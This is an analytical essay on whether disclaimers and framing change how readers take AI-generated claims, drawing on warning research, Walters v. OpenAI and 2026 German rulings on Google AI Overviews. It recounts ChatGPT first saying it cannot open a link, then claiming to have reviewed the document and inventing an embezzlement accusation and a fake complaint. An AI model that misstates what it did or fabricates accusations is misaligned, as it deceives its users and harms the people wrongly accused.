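# Do disclaimers and framing change how readers interpret AI-generated claims?

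## What a caveat can change: meaning, belief, action and blame

A disclaimer is a statement by a speaker or provider that limits what an accompanying claim asserts or guarantees. Companies that run AI chatbots commonly print one beneath the conversation, often just "AI can make mistakes", because their language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The line is easy to add, but its effects on readers and on the company's legal position are less clear. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, though, a US court relied partly on such warnings when it held that a false answer did not state facts.

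In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot about Anna Reyes, the treasurer of a small charity, and the answer includes the sentence "Reyes faced an embezzlement charge in 2021." She was never charged with anything. The screen shows the words "AI can make mistakes" in small grey type at the bottom.

The footer could change the sentence's meaning, or what the reader takes it to assert. The sentence reads as a report of fact without the footer, but a reader who sees the footer might conceivably understand something weaker, closer to a draft that someone still has to check. Defamation law depends on this meaning, which courts decide by asking how a hypothetical "reasonable reader" would understand the statement. Belief is separate from meaning, since a reader can understand that the sentence accuses Reyes of a crime and think it probably wrong, or take it for a guess and still come away half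 convinced. Action can differ from both, as when someone who doubts the charge stops donating anyway because that is the easy way to be careful.

A caveat can also change how readers, as well as courts, assign blame. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users and asked them to imagine wrong answers marked with different confidence levels. One participant was forgiving of a wrong answer marked "low confidence", because he had at least known it was uncertain. Another said that a wrong answer marked "high confidence" would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI. Both answers would be equally false, so the mark changed only how the users judged the provider.

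The economist Viscusi (1996) pointed out in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law* that firms can be liable for warning too little but face no penalty for warning too much. A firm unsure of what will satisfy a court therefore has a reason to add warnings whether or not they help anyone. This may partly explain why the footer is there. But the comparison with product warnings fits the Reyes case badly, because a label on drain cleaner protects the person who reads it, and Reyes is not the reader. She may never see the footer, and it helps her only if it changes what other people think or do.

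### Kinds of caveat

The footer in the example is a generic disclaimer, worded the same for every output, from recipes to criminal accusations. A specific caution identifies the doubtful claim and gives the reason for doubt, as in "No court record supports the embezzlement charge; check before repeating it." A label is attached to one item of content and may describe its accuracy ("Disputed") or its provenance ("AI-generated"). An "AI-generated" label doesn't mean the content is false, since plenty of AI-generated text is true. A hedge is wording within the claim that lowers its stated certainty, as in "I'm not sure, but Reyes may have faced an embezzlement charge." Hedging is one form of framing, which is how a writer or system presents a claim (as fact, opinion, guess or someone else's report) while its content stays the same.

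Research on warnings for physical products gives a rough standard for wording AI disclaimers. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) recommended four components: a signal word such as "Danger", a description of the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and instructions for avoiding the hazard. They wanted the last three to be explicit, so a chemical label should say "Severe lung injury can result" rather than just that the user could be injured. "AI can make mistakes" names a hazard only in broad terms and leaves out the consequences and instructions.

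### From notice to action

Wogalter and colleagues also set out a model of how warnings affect behaviour. A warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who has to pay attention to it, understand it, fit it with existing attitudes and beliefs, and be motivated to comply. A failure at an early step blocks the later ones. For caveats on AI answers, it helps to add a step that the model does not separate out, in which the reader applies the warning to the particular claim on the screen. With that step added, the reader has to notice the caveat, understand it, apply it to the claim, believe the claim less, and act differently.

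Many warnings fail because people don't read them. Viscusi cites a study in which only 69 to 74 percent of patients given leaflets with their prescription drugs claimed to have read them, and people have more reason to read about a drug they are about to swallow than about a chatbot. The disclaimer in a chatbot's footer is well placed, since warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space, but its small grey type makes it easy to miss.

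Readers who notice a label on an AI answer may still disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, all under 30, and some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between these interpretations within one conversation. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. The sample is too small and too narrow in age to show how common each interpretation is.

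A generic footer is probably weakest at helping readers apply the caveat to the claim at hand. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, describe systems that give the same warning for large and trivial dangers. Their main example is California's Proposition 65, which required a cancer warning on products above a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, a level they put at less than a ten-thousandth of the cancer risk of smoking. Yet when Viscusi showed such a warning to 99 adults, 69 percent thought it implied the same risk as the 1966 cigarette warning. That misjudgement causes excess alarm, but Robinson and colleagues expect that once such warnings become common, people will stop paying attention to any of them, including the few that matter. A footer that appears under every AI answer is an extreme case of the same design.

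People who doubt an AI's claims do not always act on that doubt. In an experiment on health questions, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who had read detailed descriptions of AI risks often wrote that they should verify important information, but rarely wrote what they would verify or how. Not acting on a warning can also be reasonable. Viscusi gives the example of someone who understands the label on a household cleaner but decides that the small risk is not worth the discomfort of wearing rubber gloves. Likewise, a user who asks a chatbot for a film's running time may fully understand the warning and still not check the answer.

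### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Experimenters rarely observe this whole sequence. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things that studies tend to conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and they separate attempted from successful verification because a person can look something up and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision.

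None of these guarantees another. A reader may doubt the sentence about Reyes but have no time to check it, and pass it on to the charity's board. Another may search her name, find an unrelated Anna Reyes with a criminal record, and become more confident in the sentence. A third may reject the answer without checking it because chatbots annoy him. A study that recorded only the final decision would count the third reader as a success for the warning, and could not distinguish him from someone who had found the truth.

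This matters for reading the evidence because researchers mostly measure reliance. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers often infer greater skepticism from lower reliance without having measured skepticism. Inferring lower reliance from greater skepticism can also be wrong. In one experiment they review, a warning about AI as a source lowered general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods.

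### One hundred answers

A measurable fall in reliance can be good or bad, depending on which answers people stop relying on. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 true and 10 false, and users who see no caveat accept 95 percent of each kind. A generic warning might lower acceptance to 80 percent for both kinds. If a specific caution were attached mainly to doubtful answers, users might instead accept 93 percent of the true answers and 40 percent of the false ones.

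| | True answers accepted (of 90) | False answers accepted (of 10) | Share of accepted answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 85.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| Generic warning | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Specific caution | 83.7 | 4 | 95% |

The generic warning removes 1.5 false beliefs and 13.5 true ones, while the specific caution removes 5.5 false beliefs and 1.8 true ones. The two differ in their effect on discernment, the gap between a reader's acceptance of true claims and acceptance of false ones. The gap is zero with no caveat (95 minus 95) and under the generic warning (80 minus 80), but 53 percentage points under the specific caution. A researcher who tested only false answers would see acceptance fall in both cases and might call both warnings effective.

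Whether the generic warning is worth having depends on the stakes. Robinson and colleagues value a product warning by taking the gains to people who rightly stop using the product, then subtracting the losses to people who wrongly stop and the usually smaller harm of worrying those who continue. By the same accounting, the generic warning in the table is worthwhile only if preventing one false belief matters more than losing nine true ones. That seems absurd for film running times but may well be right for accusations of embezzlement, which is a fair argument for blunt warnings where errors do serious harm. The specific caution is worthwhile even if preventing a false belief matters only about a third as much as losing a true one.

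An example outside AI resembles the generic row. In 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration advised pregnant women and others of childbearing age to avoid certain fish high in mercury, while noting that seafood was good for them. According to a study of purchase data reported by Robinson and colleagues, at-risk households cut back on all seafood. They consumed less mercury but also lost beneficial fatty acids, for a net health loss worth about $30 per household. Switching to low-mercury fish would have produced a gain of about $587. A caveat that only lowers trust in a chatbot should likewise be expected to help when the chatbot is wrong and hurt when it is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to look up information, trust was associated with better results when the chatbot's answer was right and worse results when it was wrong.

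Readers can apply a warning only where it is relevant, at least when the warning is specific and the readers are experts. In 1963 drug companies began warning doctors that the antibiotic tetracycline could permanently stain the teeth of children up to the age of eight. Viscusi shows that prescriptions for that age group then fell steeply, while use among older patients, whom the staining did not affect, tapered off only around 1972.

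### What the reader already expects

The tetracycline warning gave doctors a fact they could use. For Viscusi, the main test of any warning is whether it supplies new information in a convincing way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why a generic footer is unlikely to pass. Under the rule, a footer makes an answer more likely to be false only if it appears more often on false answers than on true ones. A generic footer appears on every answer, so a reader who already expects 10 of the chatbot's 100 answers to be false has no reason to change that estimate for any one of them. If a specific caution instead appeared on six of the ten false answers and four of the ninety true ones, an answer with the caution would have a 60 percent chance of being false. An answer without it would have a chance of about 4 percent, so the absence of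 a caution would also be informative.

A reader who assumed the chatbot was never wrong could learn only a little from the footer, because "can make mistakes" is true at any error rate above zero.

Evidence from other warnings fits this account fairly well. A US campaign urging drivers to buckle up, advice they had all heard before, had raised seat belt use from 11.3 to only 13.9 percent after two years, against a target of 25 percent. Labels that gave people new information did better. In a survey that Viscusi describes, researchers asked more than 300 chemical workers to estimate their yearly chance of injury, showed them a label for a substance that would supposedly replace the ones they handled, and then asked again. The average estimate rose from 9 to 26 percent for asbestos and from 10 to 31 percent for TNT, and fell from 12 to 6 percent for sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). These were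 stated beliefs about a hypothetical job, but they moved in the direction that each label warranted.

Many chatbot users are closer to the drivers than to the chemical workers. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and were more favourable to guidance on checking results. The researchers work at Google, which sells such systems, and at the research arm of the Ad Council, but the finding reflects poorly on the general warning that the industry usually puts in the footer. The other 30 percent did not express the view that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and "sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in a thousand.

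People also do not revise their beliefs as neatly as the formula assumes. In *Dinner with Bayes*, Hammitt and Rheinberger gave people information about the average risk of foodborne illness, and about a quarter either ignored it or changed their estimates in ways inconsistent with Bayesian learning. Some readers who already expect errors may therefore still react to a reminder, perhaps because it brings back something they had stopped thinking about. The seat belt campaign suggests, however, that the effect of reminders can be small.

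## How Walters v. OpenAI used warnings to decide what an answer meant

The accusation against Anna Reyes resembles a real one from May 2023, when ChatGPT produced a summary of a lawsuit that wrongly named Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights commentator, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, for defamation in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts leave nothing for a jury to decide.

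### The exchange

The user was Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and a board member of the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of what he did next. It is partisan but follows the chat log row by row.

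Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, pasted only the link, and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read or retrieve documents. When Riehl pasted the link again, ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. Riehl asked "can you read this" and pasted the link once more. ChatGPT answered yes and named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

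Riehl had been friends with Walters for more than ten years and knew Walters had never held either post. He asked ChatGPT for the passage about Walters, and it produced one. When he asked for the whole complaint, it produced an invented one with the wrong case number, according to a filing by Walters excerpted in the law blog post *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* (The Volokh Conspiracy). Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number led him to an unrelated case. When he asked about news reports, ChatGPT returned a notice that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him that none of it had happened. Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish that the summary was untrue, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He never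 published the accusation.

Throughout, a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had twice accepted the Terms of Use, which carried a similar warning and advised users to check output for accuracy, including by having a human review it.

The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed at the time. OpenAI maintained that he immediately recognized the output as wrong. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted the same deposition to dispute this. Riehl had called the statements "very convincing" and testified, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." He had consulted his business partner, who agreed that they could be true. He had also seen the notice about internet access but disbelieved it because later replies persuaded him that ChatGPT could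 get online. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl at one point suspected that ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files closed to the public.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side's lawyers suggested, because Riehl could know that the output misdescribed the Ferguson complaint and still wonder whether his friend had stolen money.

### The "actual facts" test

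Under Georgia law, a defamation plaintiff must show that readers could reasonably understand the statement as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff" or real events in which the plaintiff took part. For this test, Georgia's courts drew on *Pring v. Penthouse*, a 1982 federal case about a fantastical magazine story featuring a beauty queen. The test suits such material because a story may attribute outrageous conduct to a recognizable person without any sensible reader taking it as a report. But a label doesn't settle the matter. As Walters reminded the court, Georgia's Court of Appeals held in *Smith v. Stewart* (2008) that words can be libellous even in a book sold as a novel, if readers could reasonably take them as describing real facts about a real person.

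Judge Cason held that the ChatGPT output failed this test. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, and the law firm memorandum Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) both quote from her reasoning, which comes to roughly this:

1. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could understand it as stating actual facts about the plaintiff.
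2. The reasonable reader stands in the position of the person who received the statement, here Riehl, and has "time for reflection".
3. A reader in Riehl's position had seen repeated warnings about errors, had met fabricated answers before, had notice that ChatGPT could not open the link, and had the real complaint to compare.
4. Such a reader would not have believed that the output stated actual facts about Walters "without attempting to verify it".
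5. Therefore the output did not state actual facts about Walters, and it was not defamatory.

Premise 2 makes the holding narrow because it relies on facts about a particular reader, who knew the accused man, sat on the supposed victim's board and had the source document. A member of Reyes's charity board who typed her name into a chatbot would have none of these advantages.

The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is harder to defend, because premise 4 concerns what a reader believes and does, while the conclusion concerns what the words mean. If anything, the urge to verify suggests that the reader has taken the words as a factual claim, since otherwise there would be nothing to check. One can defend the step by reading "stating actual facts" more strictly, so that a statement counts only if the speaker seems to vouch for it. On that reading, the output was closer to an unchecked lead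 that an editor wouldn't print. This view of chatbot output is coherent, but it needs considerable support from the context, and the facts that the court relied on differ in how much they provide.

### Which facts did the work

The table sorts those facts by kind and by whether Riehl had them when the false accusation appeared. One of them, that ChatGPT's replies were inconsistent, comes from the lawyer Vu's (2025) summary of the order in *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*.

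| Fact the court used | Kind | Before the accusation against Walters? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the Terms of Use and elsewhere in the service | Generic disclaimer | Yes |
| Notice that ChatGPT could not open the link | Warning specific to this exchange | Yes, but later replies contradicted it |
| Notice that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit | Warning specific to this exchange | No |
| Replies that contradicted one another | Sign of trouble in this exchange, though not a warning | In part |
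| Riehl's past experience of "flat-out fictional" answers | Riehl's own knowledge | Yes |
| The real complaint, which Riehl could consult | Riehl's own knowledge | Yes |
| Riehl's finding, within about 90 minutes, that the output was untrue | Riehl's actual disbelief | No |

If a statement gets its meaning when someone reads it, the knowledge notice could not have shaped that meaning, because it arrived many messages later. The court could count the notice only because its reasonable reader has time to reflect and so considers the conversation as a whole. OpenAI argued that the knowledge cutoff should have put any user on guard from the start, since a help page described it. Walters replied that nothing showed Riehl had known of it.

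The notice about the link came in time, and because it was specific, it was the best warning in the case. But ChatGPT later contradicted it, first by purporting to have reviewed the document and then by answering "yes" when Riehl asked if it could read the link. Riehl noticed and understood the warning, and he was hardly careless to stop believing it because of those replies.

Riehl's disbelief is also weak evidence about the warnings. According to Walters, Riehl testified that he did not know the statements were false until he had spoken to Gottlieb. A telephone call and the searches before it settled the question. The footer may have encouraged him to check, and so may his earlier experience of invented answers. He testified that he was always skeptical of ChatGPT and understood the need to check its output, but this doesn't show which of the two made him skeptical.

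OpenAI also argued that a statement cannot be defamatory if the people who read it did not take it as factual, and Goldman reports that the court accepted something like this. Such a rule makes sense, since an accusation that nobody believes does little damage to a reputation. But the rule does not depend on disclaimers, and it would protect a speaker who gave no warning if the only listener did not believe the accusation.

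### With only the footer left

If the user had never caught ChatGPT inventing anything, did not have the complaint, and had received no notice about links or dates, the line below the text box would be the only support for premise 4.

The line probably couldn't turn "Walters embezzled funds" into something less than a statement of fact, because it was also on the screen in Riehl's first conversation, when ChatGPT accurately summarized the sections he had pasted in. If it weakened the false claim, it also weakened "the foundation is suing the attorney general", and a user who read everything this way could not learn from ChatGPT what any document contained. As in the earlier point about Bayes' rule, the notice about the link was more informative because it appeared only in the conversation that went wrong.

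OpenAI could maintain that no output states facts, including the accurate summary, and earlier in the case it came close to doing so. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the research project's page on the lawsuit, describes the company as pointing to its disclaimers and suggesting that "probabilistic" outputs can never really be fact. But how a system generates a sentence doesn't determine what a reader understands by it. In its Terms of Use, OpenAI also advised users to evaluate the accuracy of output, which makes sense only if the output contains claims that can be accurate or inaccurate.

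In January 2024, the same judge refused to dismiss the suit (Superior Court of Gwinnett County, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*), although the disclaimers already existed. Before its second, successful attempt, OpenAI added evidence, including Riehl's testimony about what he knew. The refusal is consistent with the view that the disclaimers were not enough on their own, but it is weak evidence because the order gives no reasons and a judge at that stage has to take the plaintiff's allegations as true.

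In the passage that Goldman quotes, the judge described a reasonable user who knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and had also received the disclaimers. She did not have to decide whether the disclaimers would have been enough without that experience. Quinn Emanuel therefore calls the grounds narrow and considers the outcome for a user unaware of hallucinations an open question. Courts in 2026 have given AI warnings less weight.

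### Fault and damages

OpenAI would have won even if the first holding had gone the other way. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court gave three independent reasons for rejecting the claim. Either of the other two, the lack of fault or the lack of recoverable damages, would have been enough on its own.

On fault, Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate, but the judge said this would amount to strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the defendant was. She also found that he was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had no evidence of that either.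 On damages, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, and he could not get presumed damages without proving actual malice.

The judge also considered the warnings when deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. In a passage quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge counted "robust and recurrent warnings" as part of the reasonable care that OpenAI had taken, alongside its efforts to reduce errors. A warning can be evidence of care even if it doesn't change how any reader understands any sentence. The order therefore used the same disclaimers to help decide both what the answer meant and whether OpenAI was at fault, and a generic disclaimer seems much better suited to the second question.

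Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI, because a company that constantly tells users its product may produce falsehoods plainly knows that it is spreading them. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the think tank AEI, reports that the judge distinguished knowing a mistake is possible from being aware that "the specific challenged output itself" is probably false.

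That rule about malice is sensible, but it fits poorly with the first holding. If OpenAI's general knowledge of errors is not enough to show it knew the Walters output was false, a reader should learn equally little about that output from a general warning of errors. The order avoids outright contradiction because the legal standards differ and because Riehl had far more to go on than the warning. The two holdings would be much harder to reconcile in a case where the reader had only the footer.

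### The gossip and the columnist

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He argued that libel law would look very different if many disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. If anything, the comparison is generous to OpenAI, because the gossip warns the listener about a particular story, while ChatGPT's footer doesn't tell readers which answers to doubt.

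*Large Libel Models?* (2023), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, made a similar argument before the ruling. Libel law has long held people liable for passing on rumours that they openly describe as unconfirmed, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing a notice that its stories may contain mistakes. The newspaper comparison was weaker in May 2023, when Riehl was using a model with no internet connection, because readers had better reason to trust a newspaper than a chatbot. But as chatbots become more accurate, it becomes more reasonable to take their answers as fact, so an unchanged footer would count for less each year.

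*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) is the leading US Supreme Court decision on whether a speaker can disclaim an accusation by how they frame it. A newspaper columnist had implied that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath, and the newspaper defended the column as opinion. The Court refused to create a general exemption for opinion. It reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" still implies that they know facts showing that Jones lied.

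Riehl's testimony illustrates how this happens. He saw an accusation that did not match the document in front of him, and he guessed that ChatGPT had another source he could not see. That was his own inference, but a fluent, detailed accusation invites it, and a warning about inaccurate information does little to rule it out. Still, *Milkovich* does not show that Judge Cason reached the wrong result. The Supreme Court kept protection for statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts, which is close to the Georgia test, and she relied on much more than a prefatory phrase. *Milkovich* counts mainly against extending her ruling to cases that rest on a prefatory phrase alone.

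OpenAI also cited precedents, including a federal appeals decision that courts "must give weight to cautionary terms" used by a publisher. In several of these cases, the disputed statement itself contained hedges. The text in *Pace v. Baker-White*, for instance, was full of phrases such as "could", "we believe" and "we do not know". Walters answered that these cases concerned opinions, predictions and advice, while ChatGPT had presented the embezzlement as fact and OpenAI had supplied only generic disclaimers. His argument seems stronger, because a reader who sees "we believe" in a sentence knows which claim the writer is unsure of. OpenAI's closest precedent was *Eros International v. Mangrove Partners*, where the publication disclaimed the accuracy of any information it reported, but Walters argued that the decision depended on a prediction that an audit "should prove" fraud.

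Goldman called the lawsuit terrible, but he also wrote that if disclaimers like OpenAI's suffice to defeat defamation liability, "this litigation genre is moot". Any provider can easily add a footer, so a rule that a footer is enough would in practice give them all immunity. Courts may have good reasons to grant or refuse AI companies immunity, but those reasons would have to concern the value of the technology and who should pay for its errors, and what a reader understood by a sentence about Mark Walters has little bearing on them.

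### The case for the ruling

The AEI commentary defends the result because it gives AI companies a reason to warn users repeatedly and invest in reducing errors. It also gives journalists a reason to verify what a chatbot produces, since they can still be liable if they publish it. Riehl's conduct supports this argument. He could easily check the story and did, and the accusation reached only a few people who were trying to find out whether it was true. There is a good case for putting the burden on the person best placed to catch the mistake, particularly when the company cannot review each answer before the user sees it.

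The argument for crediting warnings is strongest for ChatGPT's notice about the link. Quinn Emanuel concludes that companies should design systems to warn users when the model lacks access to the information requested. If courts gave such notices real credit and footers very little, the ruling would reward useful candour. But the order credited both, and companies already have reason to over-warn, as Viscusi argued about product labels. The order's treatment of inconsistency creates an odder incentive. ChatGPT gave a correct warning and then contradicted it, and the court counted the contradiction in OpenAI's favour, as further evidence that a reasonable reader should have been suspicious.

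The defence also does less for the people an answer is about. Before the ruling, AEI observed that if OpenAI's arguments prevailed, suing an AI company for defamation might become a "fool's errand", even where a suit against a reckless journalist could succeed. But many readers who harm the subject of an answer never publish anything. If an employer drops a job applicant after consulting a chatbot, the applicant has no article to sue over and may never learn why they were dropped.

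### Prediction or norm

Judges can treat the reasonable reader as a prediction of how real people in that position would understand the words, or as a standard for how they ought to read them. The order seems to lean towards the second. Its reader reflects, weighs the whole conversation and verifies before believing, which describes good practice, and the judge applied that standard as a matter of law, without asking a jury how it understood the words.

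If the standard is a prediction about how readers interpret an answer, experiments are directly relevant. Researchers could show people the embezzlement answer with no warning, with the footer, or with a notice that the system could not open the document, and then ask what the answer claims about Walters. They would need to ask separately whether participants think the claim is true. A survey finding that most people know AI makes mistakes wouldn't show how they interpret a particular answer. Participants would also have to resemble the reader in *Walters*, an experienced user who had the source document. Riehl is only one reader, and he reported suspecting his friend.

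The Georgia test is whether readers *could* reasonably understand the words as fact. Even a perfect experiment would leave the court to decide how many readers must understand them that way. Suppose that 30 percent of participants who saw the footer still took the answer as a factual report. A plaintiff would argue that 30 percent is enough, because a false accusation can ruin someone even if most readers don't believe it.

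If the standard is about how readers should behave, a finding that people ignore footers does not refute it. Experiments would still help show whether people can meet it. It is reasonable to expect a user to check an accusation against a document they already have. It is less reasonable to expect them to keep heeding a warning after the product has withdrawn it, and an experiment could measure how many people manage to.

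Experiments could also show how often readers are less careful than the normative standard expects, and therefore how much harm it leaves people like Reyes to bear. Reyes could lose her post because a board member read carelessly and believed the charge against her. Under a normative standard, the provider could answer that a better reader would have checked.

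## Later rulings that gave AI warnings less weight

Google made much the same argument to the Munich Regional Court I in 2026, after its search engine wrongly linked two publishers to subscription scams. Its lawyers said that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it against the links provided. On 28 May the court ruled for the publishers. In July a judge in Delaware did not accept Google's disclaimers as a reason to dismiss a defamation suit. Unlike the readers in these two cases, the journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI* had the source document and knew the accused man.

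### A scam accusation in the search results

The claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. When users typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that Google shows above the ordinary results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces it. The overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and listed subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. It then gave advice on resisting payment demands. A second version, six days later, added surprise bills for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed phone calls. Both versions cited a law firm's article that had nothing to do with the claimants.

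In Germany, a search engine is normally responsible for the pages it links to only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, but the judges considered the overview Google's own statement. They asked whether a sensible average user would see Google as taking responsibility for the content. The AI had answered the question in its own words, organized the answer under its own headings and added advice. Above all, some of the accusations appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers could hardly sue the owners of those pages over those accusations, so treating Google as a mere intermediary would have left a gap in the publishers' protection.

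### The reader who stops at the summary

The judges accepted that users could check the overview against the linked pages and might usually know that they needed to. They held that this made no difference, because a speaker is normally still liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule when people read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete claim by itself, the publisher cannot defend it by pointing to what the inside pages add. The judges reasoned that an overview is also complete in itself and that this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users ordinarily had no reason to check it.

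The court was willing to suppose that users know AI answers need checking, but it found that they had no reason to check this one. These positions are compatible, because someone can know that AI makes mistakes and still see nothing in a particular answer that prompts them to check it. Generic footers are weak for the same reason. But the finding that users had no reason to check is an assumption. The judges supported it with press-law precedents and cited no evidence of how people read overviews.

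Accounts of the ruling differ on whether Google had displayed a warning. Some say the court found a disclaimer insufficient, but Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, that the overview carried no visible warning. The judgment supports Vetrugno. In LG München I, the judges mention a heading that identified the text as an AI overview and a three-dot icon that opened a box called "Information on the source", but they neither quote a disclaimer nor rule on one. They evidently did not regard the heading as a hint of unreliability, which is sensible because it labels the text's origin and not its accuracy.

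The court therefore rejected an argument based on what users generally know about AI. It did not decide what would happen if "AI can make mistakes" appeared directly beneath the accusation. A visible warning would at least weaken the finding that nothing suggested the output was unreliable. But people who read only the headline will often miss a warning in small grey type too.

The judges also noted that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This is slightly overstated, since a summary that needs checking can still direct a user to the right page, and many answers aren't worth checking. But it is a fair reply to a company that promotes a feature as a shortcut and then defends it by saying that users should check the links themselves.

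Checking the source might still not have exposed the error. A reader who opened the law firm's article would have found a warning about a different business. But according to the overview, Verlagshaus24 used several names to make itself harder to identify, so the reader could easily have taken the unfamiliar name as confirmation. Riehl, the journalist in *Walters*, made a similar guess even with the real complaint in front of him.

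### Fact, opinion and summary

In *Walters*, the finding that the output did not state actual facts was enough to defeat the claim. The Munich judges similarly classed the opening sentence of Google's overview as an opinion, because calling a business dubious is partly a value judgement, but they prohibited it anyway because it rested on a false connection with other companies. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm produced the sentence and it did not express anyone's conviction. A provider that insists its answers are only machine output may therefore weaken its claim to the protection that human opinions receive.

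Wording inside the claim has more legal effect than a separate warning. The judges cited a 2025 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court, which held that a conclusion generally counts as opinion if the average reader can recognize it as conjecture. "Verlagshaus24 may be connected with this company" would have had a better chance of meeting that test than a flat assertion with a footer below it. The hedge might still not have been enough, since opinions based on false facts get less protection.

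On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II made a different assumption about readers. A perfume company had brought trademark and competition claims over AI Overviews that named its brands alongside links to cheaper imitations. According to the law firm Grünecker's commentary *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges took users to understand the overviews as summaries of other websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication. The facts of the two cases also differed. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* points out that the Berlin overview accurately repeated what other sites contained, while the Munich overview had invented a connection.

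The Munich accusation would still be harmful under the Berlin assumption. Someone who takes the overview as a summary of other websites will conclude that those websites accuse Verlagshaus24 of fraud. The accusation is the same whoever seems to be making it, and it may be more convincing if several sources seem to agree.

### Complaints and corrections

Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling, according to CNA's *Google to challenge German ruling*, published on 12 June. Search Engine Journal, relying on the technology site The Decoder, reports that Google settled before a higher court ruled. Neither side would explain why the case ended or whether money changed hands, according to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*. No higher court has therefore reviewed the judgment, though Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the broader question in another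 case.

On 24 September 2026 the Regional Court of Aachen relied on the Munich reasoning when it ordered Google to stop attributing another man's misconduct to a doctor. The false account came from AI Mode, a part of Google Search that gives longer AI-written answers. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) introduces the case by asking whether it is enough for a search company to point out that its technology is prone to error. The Aachen order is a weak precedent on that question because the court issued it on an emergency basis without first hearing Google.

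Both the doctor and the Munich publishers had complained to Google before going to court. Complaints also mattered in a Hamburg order of September 2025 about invented customer criticism in an AI Overview. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the Hamburg judges required Google to act once the affected business showed that a statement was false, but did not hold it liable for every error. Vetrugno also cites a Hamburg decision from the same month on a chatbot's fabrication (324 O 461/25). He describes it as an application of personality rights and does not mention warnings.

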